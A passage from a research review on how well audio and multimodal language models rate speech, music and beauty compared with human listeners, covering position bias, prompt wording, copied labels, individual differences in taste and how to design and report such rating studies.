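Sending the two clips as separate files instead of one joined recording doesn't reliably fix position bias. It reduced GPT-Audio's bias on the clean and noisy pairs from 97% to 61%, but the model then chose the clean clip only 39% of the time. When Gemini had to say which of two clips had the same speaker as a third, it was right 88% of the time with joined clips, but with separate files it chose the same position in every pair.

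### Changing the wording and the surrounding text

In the fourth music test, the researchers asked for the same rating in three ways. The first instruction asked for "the overall musical quality of the clip", the second asked how good the music was overall, and the third told the model to act as an expert music critic and score the "overall musical impression". On the same 300 clips, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts ranged from −0.01 to 0.21 depending on the wording. Correlations for the five models under the first wording varied by about the same amount, from 0.04 to 0.24.

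With only 300 clips, each correlation could be off by about 0.11, so some of this variation is chance. But the effect remained when the researchers ran two of the models on all 2,748 clips. Across wordings, the correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 for Music Flamingo and from 0.13 to 0.31 for Qwen3-Omni. The third wording gave both models their lowest correlation, even though it was closest to the overall musical impression that the experts had rated. Copying the panel's instructions would therefore not have given a researcher the best wording.

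Wording mattered less for other comparisons. Among clips from one generator, Qwen3-Omni's correlation varied only between 0.23 and 0.30. For how well clips matched the request, its correlation stayed at 0.34 or 0.35 over all clips. For four of the models, scales from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9 gave nearly the same ratings as the scale from 1 to 5. A yes-or-no question ("Is the overall musical quality of the clip good?"), scored by the probability of "yes", raised Audio Flamingo 3's correlation from 0.17 to 0.32 on the 300 clips.

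An earlier question in the same conversation can also affect a rating. When the researchers asked for the probability that a clip matched its request and then for a rating of the match, three of the four smaller models gave ratings that followed their own stated probability more closely than the rating they gave without that question. Agreement with the experts didn't improve. In Siedenburg and Saitis's study of instrument notes, ChatGPT rated three notes on 20 scales in one reply, so its later ratings may partly depend on its earlier ones.

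Labels in the prompt can have a much larger effect. Park and colleagues played 240 acted recordings to the six models and asked which of eight emotions each expressed. They also gave the models a written description of the recording that included the emotion another program had detected. When that label was wrong, Gemini's accuracy fell from 47% to 10% and GPT-Audio's from 29% to 0%, although both still received the recording. The accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3, the most accurate model without the label, fell from 68% to 38%.

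The models mostly ignored wrong labels about which language a person was speaking. Park and colleagues conclude that a model copies a label when it can't work out the answer from the audio. Their evidence from the written descriptions is weakened by the transcripts included in them, since a French transcript, for example, reveals the language. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving the models only the recording and a suggested label. Gemini repeated a wrong emotion 58% to 85% of the time, depending on where in the prompt the label appeared, but never repeated a wrong language. Audio Flamingo 3 was a clear exception, repeating the wrong language 89% of the time when the label appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions, even though it could name the language from the sound alone 99% of the time.

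Researchers often give a model extra information to help it rate, such as a reference score, a measurement or a tag like "awed". This information may replace the model's own judgement, especially on qualities it is bad at rating. Researchers can check for this by giving a few clips a false tag and seeing whether the ratings follow it.

### Changing noise, accent and voice pitch

The experiments so far changed what surrounds the recording, but Takagi and colleagues changed the recording itself. Their study, discussed in the first section, compared six trained MOS predictors with 15 Japanese listeners, who each rated all 656 samples. The predictors weren't audio models, so the results don't show how an audio model would do.

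The predictors' scores put undamaged speech and six kinds of damaged speech in nearly the same order as the listeners' ratings did. The rank correlation between the average scores and ratings for these seven types of speech was between 0.86 and 0.96 for five of the predictors and 0.75 for the sixth.

The second part of the study used synthetic speech with wrong pitch accents. In Japanese, the point where the pitch falls can change a word's meaning, so "hashi" can mean chopsticks or a bridge. Takagi and colleagues synthesised 40 sentences with the right accents, then with errors in 10% to 20% of the phrases, and then in 80% to 90%. The average human score fell from 4.00 to 3.19 and then to 2.16. No predictor's score changed by more than 0.1. The table compares the effects of noise and accent errors for three of the predictors.

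| Recording | Listeners | UTMOS | NISQA | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 3.49 | 3.35 | 4.56 | 3.81 |
| The same speech with heavy noise | 1.57 | 1.53 | 2.24 | 2.67 |
| Synthetic speech, correct accents | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| The same sentences, most accents wrong | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.84 | 3.83 |

An engineer using any of these predictors to choose between two Japanese voices could therefore pick the one that gets most of the accents wrong.

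The third part tested how scores varied with the speaker's voice, using twenty professional speakers who read the same sentences. The listeners' scores had almost no correlation with the pitch of the voice (−0.06), but five of the predictors gave lower scores to higher-pitched voices, with correlations from −0.53 to −0.79. The sixth, which was trained partly on ratings of singing, gave higher scores to higher-pitched voices (0.55). Listeners gave lower scores to slow readers and higher scores to voices with more varied pitch, while the predictors' scores hardly depended on pitch variation.

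Scores could differ between speakers for reasons other than pitch, such as recording quality, so Takagi and colleagues also raised and lowered the pitch of the same recordings by up to a factor of two. The five predictors still gave higher scores to lower-pitched speech, with correlations from −0.37 to −0.76, and the listeners still had no clear preference (0.11). A correlation only detects a steady rise or fall, so it would miss a dislike of both very high and very low pitch. Even so, using these predictors to compare two synthesisers could give the wrong result just because one uses higher voices.

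Predictors for music may have similar biases. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) examines a widely used program trained on song ratings. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, its result was that the program's predictions follow genre instead of quality.

### Does the language explain the accent result?

None of the six predictors was trained on ratings of Japanese speech, and Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the predictors missed the accent errors. They add that researchers routinely use these predictors on many languages, so the result matters for current practice whatever the cause.

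Language could be the cause in two ways. The networks inside the predictors might not register Japanese pitch accents, or they might register them without the final score depending on them. Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Prosodic ABX*, tested the first possibility on 17 networks of the type many predictors use. They took recordings of two Japanese words that differ only in pitch accent, plus a recording of one of the two by another speaker, and checked whether each network represented the third recording as closer to the matching word. The best network was wrong 19% of the time and native listeners 9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best network overall was trained on Chinese speech, so a network doesn't need Japanese training to register the accents.

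In *PASQA*, Kawamura, Shirahata and colleagues (2026) tested the second. They trained a predictor on about two million synthetic Japanese clips with deliberate accent errors, each scored by the share of the sentence affected. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ratings of 15 native listeners, who judged only how natural the accents were. Six existing predictors had correlations between −0.17 and −0.01. A version with the ordinary design of a MOS predictor reached 0.76 when trained on the same clips. On 50 pairs of clips from a different synthesiser, the new predictor chose the version with better accents 78% of the time, compared with 98% for ten listeners.

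The failure therefore comes mostly from what the predictors learned to score, and training can fix it. It is less clear whether ordinary ratings of Japanese speech would be enough, because Kawamura and colleagues trained only on calculated scores for accent errors. Results from Bamgbose and colleagues suggest that training on the same language may not be enough, because predictors had trouble with English words stressed on the wrong syllable.

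### Preferences that listeners share, and ones they don't

Some of the cues that influence audio models also influence people. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* reports an experiment that changed one property of a recording at a time and compared six speech-rating models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, with 15 listeners. Five of the models could compare pairs of recordings.

| Change | Listeners who preferred the changed clip | Average of the five models |
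|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 61% | 58% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 55% | 71% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 41% | 53% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 22% | 40% |

Ties count as half. The researchers call the preference for louder clips a shortcut, since turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. That is right if the aim is to find the better synthesiser. But a model meant to predict listeners' judgements should prefer the louder clip, because listeners do. In both cases the simple solution is to set all clips to the same loudness.

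The preference for richer wording is a clearer mistake. The listeners' 55% is close enough to an even split to be chance, but every model preferred the richer sentence. Length alone didn't explain the models' preference, since adding silence to the shorter clip or repeating its words didn't make them choose it. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its answer lowered its preference from 70.1% to 69.5%.

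The models' explanations rarely revealed these effects. One model preferred the louder clips, but its explanations used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody" and never mentioned loudness. A researcher who checked the ratings by reading the explanations would have no reason to suspect that loudness had influenced them.

### Failures of the rater and failures of the protocol

A model may give a bad rating because it didn't detect the relevant sound, or because it detected the sound but didn't use it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) distinguishes these cases with three tests, using one sentence synthesised in two tones of voice that call for different replies. The model had to name the emotion, then choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, and finally choose the reply from the recording alone. Some models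 passed the first two tests but failed the third. Some also did well at matching the two recordings to the replies when given both, but did much worse with a single recording, which is the usual situation.

People found part of this task hard too. Seven students chose the right reply to a single sentence only 54% to 72% of the time, so a model's failure there may be weak evidence about the model. In longer conversations, where the user became frustrated partway through, four students were right 88% to 94% of the time, so the recordings don't explain a model's failure on those items.

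Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, found direct evidence that models fail to use what they detect. In Gemma-4 12B, an open Google model, a simple classifier attached to an early layer could tell which of two passages had the higher pitch 98% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then trained parts of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni on 219 hours of audio with questions about such properties. This raised its accuracy on stress, intonation and similar tasks from 34% to 78%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75%. These questions have right answers, so the result may not carry over fully to ratings of quality. But as Kawamura and colleagues found for predictors, better training removed much of a failure that might have looked like an inability to detect the sound.

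Missing accents, being biased against high voices and confusing a clip's quality with how well it matches the request are therefore failures of the rater. Changing the order of the clips or averaging several answers won't correct them, because the error is the same each time. The researcher has to train the model on relevant examples, use a different model or ask listeners.

Position bias, copied labels and sensitivity to wording come more from the protocol, so the researcher can do something about them. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant position bias, and leaving out a label prevents the model from copying it. Wording has no equally simple fix, but testing several wordings against a sample of human ratings would show how much the results depend on it. How badly a protocol fails still depends on the model, as the clean and noisy pairs showed.

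Stronger models will probably do better on several of these tests. Peng and colleagues compared each original recording with a synthetic voice reading the same words. On questions about stress and intonation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 26 percentage points more accurate with the original recordings than with the synthetic voice, while the average gain across 19 open models was only 3 points. Qwen3-Omni, the largest of the five music models, had the least position bias.

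But larger or closed models aren't always better. GPT-Audio is closed and had one of the worst position biases on speech. The version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers gave the same position more often than the standard version on music (40% against 25%), and always did so on Park and colleagues' joined speech clips. Gemini 3 Flash copied wrong emotion labels. Qwen3-Omni's correlation with the music experts still varied by 0.18 with the wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested only models that run on a single workstation and note that closed models may behave differently, so it is unknown whether the best closed models would pass the four music tests.

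## Ratings of beauty, and differences between listeners

Most listeners who speak the language notice the same burst of noise or wrong pitch accent, so a panel's average is a sensible standard for rating such faults. Beauty is harder to rate this way because two people can hear a singer equally well, yet one may love the voice and the other dislike it. Their average rating may describe neither person's opinion. A model can therefore closely match a panel's average beauty ratings and still predict few people's tastes.

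### Shared and private taste

Psychologists divide ratings of beauty into shared taste, which people have in common, and private taste, which is particular to one person. To tell private taste from carelessness, they need each person to rate every item at least twice. If Ana gives a painting 6 when the average is 3, she may like it more than most people do, or she may have pressed the wrong key. If she gives it 6 again a week later, she probably does like it more.

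The first section's formula for agreement combined all differences between a listener's ratings and the true values into one variance, E. When listeners rate the same items more than once, we can split E into private taste, P, and random error, N. If T is the variance of the items' true values (the shared taste), two people's ratings correlate at about T / (T + P + N), and one person's earlier and later ratings correlate at about (T + P) / (T + P + N). The private share of stable taste is P / (T + P). These formulas don't account for some people giving higher ratings to everything.

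In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the private share was 74% for the artworks and 36% for the faces. Among the others, who had to rate by what people in general would like, the shares were still 68% and 27%.

Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recorded 22 trained Brazilian singers for *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*. Each sang three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke the words as if to an adult and as if to a baby. Over two sessions in Frankfurt, 62 people rated how much they liked each recording. Cronbach's alpha, in the last column, is a common estimate of a panel's reliability.

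| Style | Correlation of one listener with the average of the others | Private share | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to a baby | 0.54 | 59% | 0.95 |
| Lullaby | 0.51 | 61% | 0.95 |
| Opera | 0.49 | 61% | 0.94 |
| Pop | 0.40 | 74% | 0.91 |
| Speech to an adult | 0.36 | 75% | 0.90 |

These listeners' averages are reliable mainly because there were 62 of them, so a researcher who saw only the last column might overestimate how much they agreed. Similarly, *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that average beauty ratings of a standard set of images correlated at 0.976 between random halves of the raters, while two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40.

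Bruder and colleagues also recalculated the correlation in the second column from older ratings of images. It was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for buildings and 0.31 for artworks. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* likewise describes high agreement on faces and natural landscapes and much lower agreement on abstract images.

How much raters agree depends as much on the question as on the kind of item. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated with their own earlier ratings at 0.87 and with each other's at 0.79, so hardly any of the stable variation was private to individual raters. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so about 40% of the stable variation was private. Agreement also depends on experience. In the voice study, listeners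 with more musical training agreed more with the group about singing, but not about speech, so ratings from a panel of musicians may overstate how much the public agrees about singing.

### What a perfect predictor of the average would miss

A model that exactly predicted people's average rating of every artwork would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the average ratings of a panel like Leder and colleagues'. By their variances, its correlation with one woman's ratings would be about 0.43 for the artworks and 0.71 for the faces. If tastes follow a bell curve, it would correctly pick which of two random artworks a particular woman consistently prefers in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For two faces, it would be right in about 79% of cases. Doing better would require information about her.

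In an extreme case, ten listeners love breathy voices and hate rough ones, ten others feel the reverse, and the model rates every voice 3.

| Clip | First ten listeners | Other ten listeners | Panel's average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathy voice | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rough voice | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain voice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model's ratings match the panel's averages exactly, but on the first two clips they differ from every listener's rating by two points. Given enough clips like these, the model would also pass the alternative annotator test. When the test leaves out one fan of breathy voices, the other 19 listeners' ratings of the breathy clip are nine 5s and ten 1s. The root-mean-square distance from those ratings is 2.9 for the fan's 5 and 2.0 for the model's 3, so the model wins on that clip. It also wins on the rough clip and ties on the plain one, and the results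 are the same against each of the other listeners.

The averages would also mislead a company that wants to offer its customers two voices. Offering the breathy and the rough voice would give every listener a voice they rate 5, but the averages make that pair look no better than any other.

### Models that rate faces and photographs

The largest comparison of current models with people on beauty used faces. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) took 102 photographs that 2,513 people had rated from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). They asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 the same question, one face at a time, and averaged 6 to 41 answers from each model. QOVES, a company that sells beauty advice, ran the study.

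| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with one person | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 3.02 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | 4.41 to 4.69 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Grok | 5.21 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Three of the models ranked the faces more like the public did than a typical person did. But one person's ratings already correlate with the public average at 0.59, so by the formula from the section on replacement tests, averaging the ratings of only about two people would match a model's correlation of 0.75. The average of 2,500 people contains almost no random error, so the models must be missing much of the shared taste as well as all of the private taste. Averaging the four models would probably not help much, because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.86 and so share many errors.

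Grandas and colleagues conclude that the models overrate faces. Relative to these raters they do, but the scale makes it hard to say whether the models or the people are wrong. A face of average attractiveness should presumably get a 4, and people placed the typical face a point below that, while GPT placed it 0.4 above. In Leder and colleagues' study, women who rated faces by other people's taste gave ratings about 0.8 points higher than women who rated by their own. Models may be rating by something closer to other people's taste, but nobody has tested that explanation.

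After allowing for age and ethnicity, people rated women's faces 0.65 points higher than men's, while the models rated them 0.12 to 0.22 points higher. A study that used model ratings would therefore find only about a fifth to a third of that gap. The models' ratings didn't clearly match any one group of raters better than the others. Their pooled ratings correlated at 0.40 to 0.49 with the individuals in each group, whatever the raters' sex, age and sexual preference.

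Written critiques show individual differences in taste more directly than numerical ratings. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared photo critiques written by models with those written by people. Two human annotators and four language models judged how similar the critiques were in substance, and every critiquing model averaged between 1.81 and 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 5. People picked out a few aspects of a photo, while the models covered nearly every aspect and repeated themselves across critiques of the same photo. Withholding the photo barely changed the automatic similarity scores, so those scores are weak evidence that a model has used the photo.

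### Songs and invented words

For songs, the evidence is mostly about average ratings. For example, Qwen3-Omni's correlation of 0.67 with the experts on SongEval doesn't show whether it could predict an individual listener's favourites.

*Phonemic composition influences words' aesthetic appeal and memorability* (Matzinger and Košić, 2025) provides the human baseline for words. Matzinger and Košić invented twelve words using the linguist David Crystal's ranking of English speech sounds, which he based on how often each sound occurs in words that people call beautiful. Four words used high-ranking sounds ("snelious"), four used middle-ranking sounds ("drikious") and four used low-ranking sounds ("gruhious"). A hundred native English speakers saw and heard each word six times and repeated it aloud, typed the words they remembered, and then rated the appeal of each word twice on a scale from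 1 to 7.

| Words built from | Average appeal | Words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranking sounds | 3.60 | 53% |
| Middling sounds | 4.17 | 42% |
| Low-ranking sounds | 3.56 | 36% |

Crystal's ranking did not predict which words people would like, although people remembered the words with high-ranking sounds best. Participants' ratings were fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between the two rounds, but differed widely from person to person. The average participant preferred the middling words to the high-ranking ones, but the variation between participants in the statistical model implies that roughly one in three had the opposite preference.

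No published study appears to have tested a language model on these words. The closest are Miyakawa and colleagues' test of emotion and Waal and Cassani's test of pleasantness, but a word can be cheerful without being beautiful.

The twelve words could reveal whether a model is repeating Crystal's ranking from books, because that ranking would give the wrong answers. But twelve items are too few to measure agreement, since an observed correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. The ratings have also been openly available since December 2025, so newer models may have seen them. The participants had just spent several minutes memorising the words, which may have changed how much they liked them. The result might not hold for speakers of other languages. According to *The phoenix of phonaesthetics*, a review of research on the beauty of speech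 sounds, Crystal held that beauty depends partly on a language's own sound patterns and on cultural familiarity.

### Asking one model many times

Researchers who want the spread of opinions as well as the average might ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat each answer as one person's rating, as the timbre study did with its ChatGPT chats. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are, and at a temperature of 1 the model draws each answer from its own probabilities. If it gives "4" a probability of 0.98, about 98 of 100 answers will be 4, however much people disagree about the item.

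Several studies have found that model ratings vary much less than people's. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model judged someone's ability from sentences containing "only" or "even". The model gave the highest possible rating on every trial with "only", even at a temperature of 1, while people's ratings varied. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), repeated model ratings had smaller standard deviations than people's ratings.

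More randomness wouldn't fix this, because the model's answers also have to vary on the right items. The Twitter study found little resemblance between the items on which the model's answers varied most and those on which people disagreed most. If a model's ratings range from 2 to 4 for a voice that everyone finds plain but are always 3 for a voice that people disagree about, its overall spread could look human while its spread on each item is wrong.

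Using several models as a panel doesn't solve the problem either. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) told models to answer as people from particular cultures and asked how strongly they would express various emotions. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other and at 0.47 with people's, so a panel of models would appear to agree more than the people it represented.

### Giving the model a listener's identity

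Another approach is to tell the model whom to imitate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, did this with a 2012 US survey that asked people whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music, from opera to rap. For each of 9,249 respondents, they wrote a prompt giving the person's age, race, sex, ethnicity, education, income and type of neighbourhood. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 together answered as each person 60 times, producing 554,940 sets of answers.

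The simulated people liked too many kinds of music. Their answers badly distorted the links between tastes, such as whether people who like classic rock also like blues. They also exaggerated the differences in taste between men and women and between racial groups, and reproduced outdated links between class and taste. The commonly suspected bias, that models represent wealthy Western people better than others, explained little of the error in individual answers.

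Some of this failure comes from the method and would remain with a better model. Two women of the same age, race, education, income and neighbourhood get the same prompt, although one may love opera and the other rap. Describing a listener's identity in the prompt can therefore capture only the part of private taste that those facts predict. A model that gives these facts too much weight makes groups look more different, and the people within them more alike, than they are.

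Monjur and Nirjon also suggest assigning identities to their speech-quality model, telling it to answer as a user who is very sensitive to background noise or as one who cares mainly about loudness. This is meant to reduce the need for large listening tests. The correlations they report are with listeners' average ratings, so they can't show whether such an invented user rates speech as any real one does.

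Models do much better when given a person's own ratings. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and a language model interviewed each person about their taste. Their system used the interview and up to 255 of the person's ratings to predict the other 45. Its average error was 0.55 points, smaller than that of other participants who had studied the same ratings and interview, and smaller than the difference between the person's own ratings on two occasions.

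That last comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because two ratings by one person both contain random error, while a good prediction contains almost none. A perfect predictor of someone's stable taste would miss their first rating by only about 70% as much as their second rating does. The interview probably added little, because a conventional image network trained on the same person's ratings had an error of 0.56. Still, private taste can be predicted from enough of a person's own choices, and the language model may not need retraining. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) predicts one person's ratings with a linear regression on a general model's internal activations.

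### Disagreement can flatter a model

Human disagreement also affects how good a model looks. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) grouped items by how much people agreed on them. In one dataset, five people and Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence followed from another. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Model's agreement with the majority |
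|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seems slightly better than people over all items, but it did far worse than them on items with a clear answer. Part of that gap arises because the clear items were those on which all five people agreed, which guarantees those five a perfect score. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The model's raw disagreement rate is easier to interpret, and it was 11% on those items.

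When people's ratings differ because their tastes do, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distributions of human and model ratings. They group items by median human rating, pool the human ratings and the model's ratings separately within each group, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the example with breathy and rough voices, every clip has a median human rating of 3. The pooled human ratings are split evenly among 1, 3 and 5, while the model's are all 3. The divergence is 0.46, which shows a difference that wasn't visible in the averages.

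The divergence can also be misleadingly low, because it pools the items in a group. A model that always gave 1 to the breathy clip, 3 to the rough one and 5 to the plain one would have the same pooled ratings as the people and a perfect divergence of 0. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss errors on single items, and recommend reporting it alongside agreement on the items where people were most certain.

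### Uses that need only the average

Many users of ratings don't need to know how individual listeners differ. An engineer who tunes a phone codec has to pick one setting for all callers, and the setting with the highest average rating is a reasonable choice. Monjur and Nirjon list codec tuning, benchmarking and service agreements among the main uses of mean opinion scores. Machine raters also predict averages best, and not only for speech. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models agreed much better on the average behaviour of 25 chatbots than on single samples of it.

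| Use | What it needs besides the average |
|---|---|
| Tuning a codec or comparing two versions of a synthesiser | Nothing, if the order is right |
| Monitoring call quality against a fixed threshold | Nothing, but the level must be right too |
| Choosing equally pleasant words for an experiment | Nothing, if the analysis averages over participants |
| Choosing one default voice for a helpline | The share of callers who strongly dislike it |
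| Offering customers several voices | Which listeners like which voice |
| Recommending songs | The person's own earlier ratings or choices |
| Studying how tastes differ | Ratings from the people themselves |

A company that needs one voice for its helpline can choose badly if it looks only at average ratings. Suppose every caller gives one voice a 3, while 60% give another a 5 and 40% give it a 1. The second voice has the higher average, 3.4, but two in five callers strongly dislike it, and the company can't learn that from a model that predicts only averages.

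## How to design and report a study of machine ratings

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how natural its new synthetic voice sounds. It has 1,000 clips of the voice reading different sentences, an audio model that can rate them all, and enough money for 20 listeners to rate about 100 clips each. The model's average rating might be half a point too high. If the listeners all rate the same 100 clips, chosen at random, the laboratory can use the difference between their ratings and the model's on those clips to correct the model's average for all 1,000. Other people can check the result only if the write-up includes the right details, most of which are easy to record during the study and hard to recover afterwards.

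### The question, the clips and the listeners

The write-up should state early what the laboratory is trying to estimate, as *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends for research in the political and social sciences. Here, that is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that native English speakers would give this voice on sentences like these. Other aims would need a different study design. If the voice is for a language-learning app, the listeners should be learners, as Cooper and colleagues point out. If the laboratory wanted to find the ten worst clips, the average would not help. To claim that the model can replace a listener, the laboratory would need a replacement test, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for one.

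The draw has to be random because the correction assumes that the model's typical error on the 100 clips is the same as on the other 900. If the laboratory sent listeners the 100 clips that the model rated highest, it would pick out clips that the model had overrated, and the correction would be too large. Listeners would also give some of these clips low ratings even if all 100 were good, because people try to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the clips, as *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* describes. The letter study also showed that agreement is much higher on selected items than on random ones, so a reader needs to know how the researcher picked them. The write-up should give the number of candidate clips, the rule for the draw, and any clips left out.

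A few reference recordings, such as natural speech and a badly distorted copy, help listeners use the scale consistently, which is why ITU (2015) includes these "anchors" in its tests of intermediate-quality audio. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to equalise the volume of the systems they compare, because volume affects judgements of naturalness.

For the panel size, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* suggests starting with 12 raters and recruiting more if the reliability of their averages is below 0.8. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the new panel as a multiple of the old one:

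k = 0.8 × (1 − R) / (R × (1 − 0.8)).

If 12 people reach a reliability of R = 0.6, k is 2.67 and the study needs 32 people to reach 0.8. The guide's worked example gives k as 1.6, or about 20 people, because of an arithmetic error. Twenty people would reach a reliability of only about 0.71.

If the 20 ratings of a typical clip in the laboratory's study have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the clips' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, the reliability is about 0.94 and the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.97. The write-up should report both, along with the number of ratings per clip, because without them a reader can't tell whether a modest correlation comes from errors in the model's ratings or noise in the panel's.

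Studies that recruit listeners online need one more check, since some participants may get their answers from a chatbot. The same guide suggests testing whether any participant's ratings correlate more with a popular public model's ratings than with the other participants'.

### What the model receives and returns

The write-up should describe everything the model received with each clip, including the audio format, any cut in length, and any transcript or labels. Models copy labels and can rate a clip partly by its text. Running the model without the audio as well shows how much of its agreement with the panel comes from the sound.

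A write-up should give the exact version of the model as well as its name. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, note that "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and that one Llama release can come in sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The same model can also behave differently on a web page than through the programming interface (API), because the company may add hidden instructions to one of them, so the write-up should say how the laboratory accessed the model. It should also give the dates of the calls and confirm that the model had no memory of earlier sessions.

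The laboratory should send each clip in its own call, so that the rating of one clip can't influence the next. If cost forces it to send clips in batches, it can send each batch twice, in different orders, and correlate the two sets of ratings. The norming guide treats a correlation below 0.96 as a sign that earlier items are affecting later ones. If the model skips an item in a batch, every later rating is matched to the wrong item. Asking the model to return each item's label with its rating prevents this.

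The write-up should include the exact prompt and how the laboratory developed it. A prompt tuned on the 100 clips will look better on those clips than on the others, so the laboratory should try out prompts on separate clips and choose the main wording before the listeners start. It should also report the results for two or three other wordings. In the music study by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, changing the wording moved the correlation with experts about as much as changing the model.

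If the interface provides the probability of each digit, the laboratory should use the expected value as the score. In the music study, this raised one model's correlation with the experts from almost zero to 0.20. Otherwise, the laboratory can ask the model to rate each clip, say, ten times and average the ratings. It should report the number of repeats, the temperature setting if the model allows one, and how it handled replies without a usable number.

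A study that uses a closed model may become impossible to repeat, because companies change and withdraw their models. The norming guide gives the end of access to GPT-4.5 as an example. The laboratory can guard against this by also running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got identical scores from repeated runs of such models, and scores that correlated at 0.99 or higher on a different type of graphics card. The open-weight model may agree less with the listeners, but other people can still reproduce its ratings after the closed model has gone. The best available replication of the closed model's results may have to use a different model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams run the same specification on other model families and later versions, and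 that authors name the findings that most need this.

### Which scale to use

The laboratory also has to choose between a scale from 1 to 5 and a finer one. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 texts on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The texts came from six tasks, such as rating summaries, judging whether a statement is toxic and judging how similar two sentences are. Li and colleagues compared the average human rating of each text with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when one side gives consistently higher ratings.

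| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Agreement between people and models | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The columns for agreement among people and among models show the reliability of panel averages. These reliabilities hardly change with the scale, so they did not indicate that agreement between people and models would change with it.

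Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 is the best rating scale overall. The evidence against 0 to 10 is fairly good, since it came last for five of the six models and second for the other. The gap between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 is too small to mean much with 150 texts. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0 to 10 for chatbot answers (0.57, against 0.52 for 0 to 5) and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity (0.93 against 0.91). With only 25 texts per task, chance could easily explain those differences.

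A model's ratings can also change when only the scale changes. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores from three scales to a common range and compared them. Average agreement was 0.95 on toxicity but 0.74 on chatbot answers, where it was 0.48 for the small Mistral model. Ratings from studies that used different scales are therefore hard to compare, particularly on subjective questions.

None of the tasks involved sound. In the music study, scales from 1 to 5, 1 to 7 and 1 to 9 gave nearly the same ratings for most models, so the choice of scale probably matters less than the wording or how the score is read. The simplest choice is to give the model the listeners' scale, with the same point labels, and to report the range, the steps and any conversion.

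### Correcting the model's average with the human sample

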